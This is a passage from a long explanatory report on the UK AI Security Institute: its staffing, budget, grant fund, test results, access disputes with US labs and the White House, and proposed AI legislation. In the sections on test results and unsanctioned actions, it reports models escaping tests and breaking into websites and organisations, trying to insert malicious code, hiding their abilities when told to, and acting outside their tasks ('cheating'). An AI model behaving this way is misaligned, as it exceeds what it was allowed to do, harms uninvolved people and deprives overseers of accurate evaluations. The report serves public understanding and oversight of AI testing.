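There seems to be no public count of AISI staff who have left for frontier labs. The recent leavers who are easy to trace went elsewhere. Goebelbecker joined a charity and Leung took a university fellowship. Antony Declercq, formerly head of institutional strategy, now studies standards and regulation for frontier AI at the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.

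These three cases are only slightly reassuring. Goebelbecker and Declercq worked on strategy, and Leung came from AI governance, whereas the labs pay most for people who can build models or break their safeguards. Think tanks and charities also tend to publish profiles of new staff, while a red-teamer can join a lab of several thousand people without attracting much attention. Sunak and Matt Clifford both took jobs with Anthropic, but neither had been on AISI's research staff.

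The business appointment rules cover civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts, who leave for outside jobs. They normally apply for two years to senior civil servants and for one year to more junior staff. Junior staff need to ask permission only in certain circumstances, for instance if they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen confidential information belonging to its competitors. Most AISI testers who wanted to join a frontier lab would probably meet one of these conditions. Someone who had tested an unreleased OpenAI model, for example, would meet the first if they moved to OpenAI and the second if they moved to Anthropic.

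When a department attaches conditions to a departing official's new job, it typically forbids them to use confidential government information or lobby former colleagues. These conditions are hard to enforce because it is hard to tell whether a researcher's idea at a new company came from something learned in government. The conditions also have no statutory basis and rely mainly on the person's contract and reputation.

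A long waiting period would protect secrets better but would make AISI's recruitment much harder. A researcher who has taken a large pay cut for two years is unlikely to accept then spending six months out of work. The public also benefits somewhat if testers who leave for a lab bring better testing habits with them. The more serious danger is that a tester who hopes for a job at a company may test its model less rigorously while still at AISI. Working in teams and keeping records of each test should reduce that danger, and no case of it at AISI has become public.

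### How the budget figures fit together

Several large numbers for AISI's funding are in circulation, and adding them all together would count some of the money twice.

| Amount | Date or period | What it covers | Whether it is extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Announced in April 2023 | The Taskforce | Probably part of the £360 million |
| £240 million | Awarded in 2025 | AISI, apparently for several years | Probably part of the £360 million |
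| About £66 million a year | Reported in September 2026 | AISI's annual budget | No, a rate of spending |
| £360 million | Reported in May 2026 | Government backing for AISI | No, a total |
| £120 million | October 2026 Budget | AISI | Yes |
| £500 million | October 2026 Budget | AI testing, cyber defence and protection of public services | Presumably includes the £120 million |

The figures of £240 million and £66 million a year both come from a column in Mint. At £66 million a year, the £240 million would last just over three and a half years, so it was most likely a multi-year settlement.

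The £360 million reported by the New York Times is £20 million more than the 2023 and 2025 awards put together. Smaller sums in between might explain the difference. AISI cannot have spent all of it by May 2026, because even £66 million a year would come to only £165 million over the two and a half years since Bletchley, so the total must include money for later years. The £240 million award and the £120 million from the October Budget also add up to £360 million, but this is probably a coincidence, because the newspaper published its figure five months before that Budget.

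The Chancellor, John Healey, outlined the additional £120 million on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on 22 October governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury had presumably been planning the funding for longer than two days, but the shutdown must have made it easier to defend. Professional Security (2026) confirms that the Budget included the sum.

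HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as funding for research, testing and developing technical standards. It gives no period for spending the money, although it gives three years for a smaller grant to another institute. If AISI also has three years to spend the £120 million, its budget will rise by £40 million a year to about £106 million. Over five years, the rise would be £24 million a year.

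10 Downing Street later gave a broader figure in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which says the Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI's £120 million is less than a quarter of the £500 million. The £200 million is less than the £240 million that AISI alone was supposed to have received in 2025, so the two figures must cover different things and neither should be used to check the other.

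Staff costs can account for only part of AISI's spending. If each of 100 employees cost £200,000 a year, including pension and national insurance contributions, the bill would be £20 million, less than a third of £66 million. With 200 employees it would be £40 million. The rest can pay for computing, human trials, outside specialists and grants. AISI could probably afford to pay its best researchers more, so civil-service rules and fairness to other officials limit salaries at least as much as a shortage of money does.

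The Budget may even make hiring harder, because it also paid for a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems, and a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control. All three will need people who understand frontier models, and few such people will work for a government salary. AISI's duties were growing too. At the end of November Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies.

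The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives about $10 million a year. AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. The gap is striking, given that most frontier labs are American, but it overstates the difference between the two governments, because other American agencies and national laboratories also have people who work on the security risks of AI. The New York Times compared one year of the American budget with a British total for several years, the £360 million, or about $480 million, which makes the British body look 48 times richer.

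### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for research by people it does not employ. Its largest fund, the Alignment Project, supports work on making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI announced the fund in summer 2025. By 20 February 2026 the fund had £27 million available and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages at most £450,000 per project, and less if AISI was keeping some of the money for a second round planned for that summer. Grant holders can also get computing power, as well as advice from AISI's scientists.

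The fund avoids some of the difficulties of hiring. A mathematician in another country can work on a problem that AISI cares about without moving to London or accepting a civil-service salary. AISI can also fund speculative ideas without creating a permanent post for each one, which is useful in a field where nobody knows which approach will work.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed, but DSIT did not say how much each gave, so the four companies' combined share may be considerably more than a fifth. Other supporters included Australia's AI Safety Institute, a Canadian research institute, two British public funders and several philanthropies. One of the philanthropies was Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Eric Schmidt, who said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI regulation right.

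AISI tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already relied on them for early access, and the fund gave it another reason to stay on good terms with them. Even without a threat, AISI's managers would know beforehand that a company that disliked a test result could give nothing to the next funding round. Company money might also affect which questions researchers study, since the labs have more interest in research that makes their products dependable than in work suggesting that they should stop building them. Heidy Khlaaf had argued in 2025 that safety evaluations should be kept apart from industry partnerships, and this fund brought the two closer together.

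There are good reasons to think the damage is small. The company money goes to outside researchers, so AISI's testers do not depend on it for their salaries. OpenAI's contribution was less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, and testing could continue without it. Because several rival companies contribute, none of them can close the fund alone. The advisory board consists mainly of academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who also advised the Taskforce in 2023. The other members include the head of Redwood Research, one of the Taskforce's early partners, and a research scientist from Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind member's presence is awkward because AISI tests that company's models too.

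Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued for pooling money, saying that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A lab that funds alignment research itself will tend to choose projects that suit its own models and methods. It gives up some of that choice when it pays into a common fund. It is also reasonable for companies that create a risk to help pay for reducing it.

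OpenAI's contribution increased the fund by about a quarter, from more than £21 million. For basic research grants, that increase was probably enough to justify accepting some suspicion. Taking company money for the tests themselves would be much harder to justify. A compulsory fee, like those that drug companies pay to medicines regulators, would remove most of the problem because a company could not withhold it to show displeasure, but ministers would need a law to impose one.

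That October, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice what the government is putting into the lab. The credits are worth less than cash, because the lab can spend them only on the two companies' products and they cost the companies less to provide than the stated price. The credits also create practical dependence, since scientists who build their tools around one company's model will find it difficult to switch to another when the credits run out.

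## Test results, access to models and the missing law, 2025 and 2026

On 18 December 2025 AISI published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public analysis of how frontier models had changed since it began testing them. The report drew on tests of more than 30 systems and covered models released up to October 2025.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The table uses figures from the AI Security Institute and from *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the report.

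| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% completed (2023) | about 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Length of hacking task a model had an even chance of finishing | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |

Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 a model also completed its first expert-level task, a kind that would normally need at least ten years' experience. Much of the apprentice-level improvement may have come before 2025, since AISI had already reported 46 per cent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That figure may not be comparable with the one in the Trends Report, for which AISI generally ran each task ten times and averaged the results. Averaging gives lower scores than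 the Pass@N measure.

AISI tested models in biology and chemistry with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models exceeded the experts by up to 60 per cent. If that means 60 per cent of the experts' score rather than 60 percentage points, the best model in biology scored about 61 per cent.

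AISI also tested whether people with no scientific background could write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the other group would have. The study is better evidence of danger than a high score on a question set because it measures how much a model helps a novice. A novice would still have to carry out the instructions, but AISI checked a selection of AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible.

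AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some systems had become much harder to exploit. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In the press release, ministers cited the 40-fold figure as evidence of "huge strides", but it came from a comparison of just two models, and AISI also reported that safeguards varied a good deal between models.

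The self-replication tasks were simplified versions of what a model would have to do to copy itself onto other computers. AISI also found that models could sometimes hide their abilities during a test when testers told them to. At that point, it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself or hide its abilities.

As in its first published tests, AISI did not compare named models or companies. The report was more useful to officials than to customers because officials could see how quickly each kind of ability was improving and plan for the next year.

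### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic announcing the model. Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, AISI was testing models on hacking challenges written for secondary school students.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. For a company worried about its network, it matters more that the rate was no longer zero, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a three-in-ten chance of success, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A real network may be better defended than a simulated one.

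The speed of publication shows how much the team had improved since Bletchley. Its best-known demonstration there was an outside organisation's experiment on a model that was already public. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that AISI had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment. AISI also had the test network ready, and staff who could run it and explain the results in days.

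Ministers used the result almost at once. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a minister at the Cabinet Office, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's leaders had said in 2024 that its tests should help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene", and the letter is a clear example. Ministers intervened by advising possible victims, since they had no power to set conditions on the model itself.

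### Unsanctioned actions during AISI's own tests

In August 2026 AISI reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its evaluations. These included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to the Greek news report *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* (Reporter.gr).

AISI had also studied a wider category of behaviour that it called cheating, in which a model acts outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. Mondaq's legal commentary *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

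OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's had compromised three organisations. AISI's experience suggests that carelessness at the companies does not fully explain the problem. Testers may miss some of what a model can do if they cut it off from the internet, but leaving it connected may expose people who never agreed to take part. AISI at least published what had happened, which let other testers learn from it and gave MPs a reason to ask who checks the government's own tests.

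### What the labs changed

By 2026 AISI could plainly find faults. There is less public evidence of what the companies did about them.

Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his team tells companies about the problems it finds, and that the companies try to fix them and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us", he said. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release.

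These statements probably describe something real. A company that learns how outside testers got past an unreleased model's safeguards has an obvious interest in fixing the weakness before criminals find it. Repairing a safeguard is also usually cheaper than withdrawing a product. But Davies and Narayan were describing their own side's work, and neither named a model, a fault or a date. The companies' published documents on each model would be better evidence, especially if they described a fault AISI had found and the change that followed.

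The 40-fold improvement in safeguards is consistent with the official account but doesn't prove it. The labs have their own red teams and hire other testers, so they might have made the same improvements without AISI. To show its contribution, AISI would need to publish when it reported each fault, what the company changed and whether the attack still worked afterwards. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often publish such details once the maker has fixed the problem.

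Ministers also made claims only about repairs to models, not about decisions to release them. Anthropic limited access to its later Mythos models to approved partners, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described as organisations in the company's own Project Glasswing. The article did not connect the restriction with AISI's tests. A lab may well have delayed a launch after a private warning from AISI, but neither Davies nor Narayan claimed that one had.

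### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Outsiders have always struggled to tell which models AISI receives. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Ministers were more open when the answer was favourable. In June, Narayan's counterpart in the House of Lords told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

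That month the American government had temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later concluded that American restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a "wider protectionist shift". Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear that the US government alone would review frontier models, under a security framework the Trump administration had declined to publish.

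Mythos 5.1 was probably the first known case of Anthropic leaving AISI out of pre-release testing since the company changed its practice in June 2024. ITPro called it the first case ever, but that is wrong if Politico correctly reported in 2024 that Anthropic had launched Claude 3 that spring without giving AISI time to test it.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic. He also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants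 US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

De Zoete's letter corrected the impression that Anthropic had singled AISI out. It was less reassuring about AISI's standing, because the institute had been useful to Britain partly because the labs made an exception for it as a foreign body. He also seems to have been preparing MPs for a more modest aim, which was to test the models that represent a big advance rather than every important model. Britain would depend on somebody else to say which advances were big.

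On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing models with partners. He called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

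The evidence that the White House made the request is fairly strong. Politico's sources were the American official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, as Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reported. This suggests that the government had some say over who received the model, but it doesn't suggest that the same request explains both decisions.

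It is harder to tell what AISI lost. The American official said British testers would have to wait their turn, and if the wait was short, they might still have finished before a model's launch. Later reports, however, called the policy a ban. His claim that it covered every new frontier model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model. The British government said publicly that AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and the leading companies, but neither confirmed nor denied the request.

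The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week, proposing that Britain act as an "honest broker" on AI, with AISI playing a leading part. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham's offer depended on Britain's expertise in testing American companies' models, and Trump's officials had just shown they could affect how much of that testing Britain did.

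Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had reversed its position after he lobbied for access, according to a Telegraph report repeated in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. His lobbying may have worked, or American reviewers may have finished with some of the models during the intervening three weeks.

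Gemini 4 Argon is not evidence that the dispute was over, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the announcement did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or the September releases. Ministers were announcing the return of access, although according to the same report they had never confirmed a wider loss of it.

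Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. According to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, he told Times Radio in early December that Britain would be safer in the long run if it built more of the technology itself. That may be true, but a British frontier lab would take years to build, and AISI needed access to the next American models within months.

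### AISI's place in the Cabinet Office

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It was still part of DSIT in April 2026, when Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses, and moved in July, when Burnham broke up DSIT. By September a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering journalists' questions about Mythos 5.1 on AISI's behalf.

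Burnham also promoted Narayan to attend Cabinet and gave him a post in two departments. Byrne addressed him in September as Minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI had left the department that was buying AI for public services and trying to attract AI companies. The move puts some distance between the officials who test AI and those who set commercial policy, but less at ministerial level, because AISI's minister also has a post in the department responsible for business.

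AISI is probably closer to the Prime Minister and national security officials than before. That helps when a test result needs a quick response across several departments, or when ministers have to raise model access with the White House. But a later Prime Minister could move it again, since no Act of Parliament yet fixes its home or duties.

### The law under Andy Burnham

In 2024 Labour promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but a year later ministers were moving away from the idea. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, one of Kyle's junior ministers, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by the existing expert regulators. When asked that October about compulsory testing before release, Narayan described AISI's voluntary work and said it had tested more than 30 models.

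Sunak's 2023 white paper had proposed regulating AI at the point of use, and that approach still had the same gap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, reported that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release they thought unacceptably risky. The committee wanted a new AI bill and a single regulator to enforce it.

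By the end of November, Parliament had not passed a frontier AI Act and Burnham's government had not introduced a bill. Commentators on Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, because the current session of Parliament had begun only in May 2026. Ministers can introduce a bill without announcing it in a King's Speech, but departments compete for parliamentary time, and a bill left out of the speech needs strong support from Downing Street. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

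#### Amendments to the cyber bill

Ministers turned first to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities and had reached the House of Lords by October. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan proposed strengthening its protections against AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks. Organisations might have to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and officials would make sure that someone reviewed the serious ones.

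Accounts of the speech differ on how firm this was. Infosecurity Magazine reported that there would be amendments. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute also understood the plans as exploratory. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she objected that they gave regulators no extra powers, set no dates and required nothing of developers. She noted that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services, and not on the companies that made the AI.

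Her last point matters for AISI because a hospital can report that somebody broke into its records, but may not know that an AI agent did it or which model the agent used. The developer is more likely to have logs that show this, though developers can also be slow to notice. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare website took months to discover. He argued that a reporting rule would need to be accompanied by closer monitoring of agents while they run.

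In the same speech, Narayan told developers, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but without a law he could only ask them to comply. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", so the government at least no longer treated legislation as something to avoid.

#### The superintelligence bill

In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a much stricter law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, drafted the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

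Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security because it can get around, displace or disable the human authorities responsible for stopping it. This definition avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but officials may not know that a system meets it until somebody has built and tested the system. To address this, the bill would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone develop such a system. Officials would still have to decide which of today's models and computers count as precursors, and AISI's tests would be an obvious source of evidence.

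Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its main principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, so its main use was to put pressure on ministers. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its call for an AI bill the same month. The two proposals were quite different, but they came from partly overlapping efforts, so they are not fully independent signs of a shift in Parliament.

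Some of the pressure came from the industry. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* reported that OpenAI argued in September for mandatory national safety rules, with independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI had an interest in such rules, because rich companies can afford expensive tests more easily than new rivals can. Still, ministers could no longer assume that the labs would unite against any frontier AI law.

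#### The select committee's plan

The most detailed plan came in November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to SCL. The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards, several of which bear directly on AISI's work:

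- no statutory power to gain access to models
- no independent check on what developers claim about safety
- too few controls on training, testing and the use of models inside the companies
- no duty to report incidents and near misses
- no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment

The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, to fill these gaps. It could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks could not be controlled. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the decision. Developers would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access" and have a system reassessed when it changed significantly.

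Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help protect its working relationship with the labs. A company's engineers may speak openly to testers who want to help fix a fault, but call in their lawyers if the same people can fine the company or block a launch. Separation would not remove this problem, because companies would know that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator, but it might reduce it enough to kethe technical conversations useful. It would also let AISI go on recruiting people who want to do research.

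The timetable is a weakness. If the next session begins in late 2027, the bill is very unlikely to become law before 2028, and ministers would then have to set up and staff the regulator. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. A regulator that opened in 2028 would have to oversee models several generations newer than those that prompted the committee's inquiry.

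Burnham's own answer was largely international. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI was approaching a "tipping point". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he proposed:

- human control of AI systems
- openness from developers about risks and incidents
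- independent assessment of how companies manage those risks
- public benefit from the technology

He hoped other countries would agree to a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

His second and third safeguards resemble what the select committee wanted in British law. The committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay protections at home. Burnham could reasonably reply that rules in one medium-sized market will not make a frontier model safe for the world. But other governments may ask why Britain wants them to require independent assessment when it does not yet require it itself.

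### Voluntary access and its critics

Britain has gained a lot from voluntary access. AISI tested more than 30 systems in its first two years without any legal powers, saw several of the most capable models before release, and could publish its results on Mythos Preview in days. A compulsory system might have been slower, because lawyers would have argued over what each company had to hand over. It might also have written particular tests into law just as better ones became available. Willing companies can explain how a safeguard works and help testers use a model properly, and a legal demand for access might not secure that help.

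Supporters can also point out that the labs that matter most are American, and could launch their products later in Britain or not at all if Parliament imposed strict duties on them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued after Narayan's speech that resilience was not about "heavy-handed regulation" that would hurt British competitiveness. Ministers had worried about this since 2023. The select committee countered that effective safeguards would give smaller businesses the confidence to adopt AI. Both effects are plausible, since a law could discourage labs from launching products in Britain and still make smaller businesses more willing to buy those that were available.

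The critics mostly accept that AISI's testing is good. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's "world-class technical capacity" but said it remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a model's release and step in when testers found harm. Evidence to the select committee that autumn supported its case. Developers told MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up.

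The Hugging Face incident had prompted the same doubt. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was in the companies' own testing (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). OpenAI was cooperating with AISI at the time of the incident, but its agents escaped during internal tests, which AISI's access to finished models was never designed to cover.

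A British access law would probably not have settled the dispute of September 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain could not have threatened to keep it off the British market. If Parliament had ordered the company to hand over the model while the White House was asking it not to, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of them, and it has far more to lose in the United States. A law might have given Narayan more to bargain with, since American officials would have had to consider the sales their companies could lose in Britain, but the decision would still not have been his.

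The law would have been more useful when Anthropic released Claude 3 in the spring of 2024. No foreign government was involved and the company wanted British customers, so it would have found a legal requirement hard to ignore. The law would also help with companies that have promised little, such as Meta, and with models already on sale when AISI finds a serious fault. At present AISI can tell the company and warn ministers, who can warn the public. A regulator could order the company to suspend the service in Britain until it had fixed the problem.
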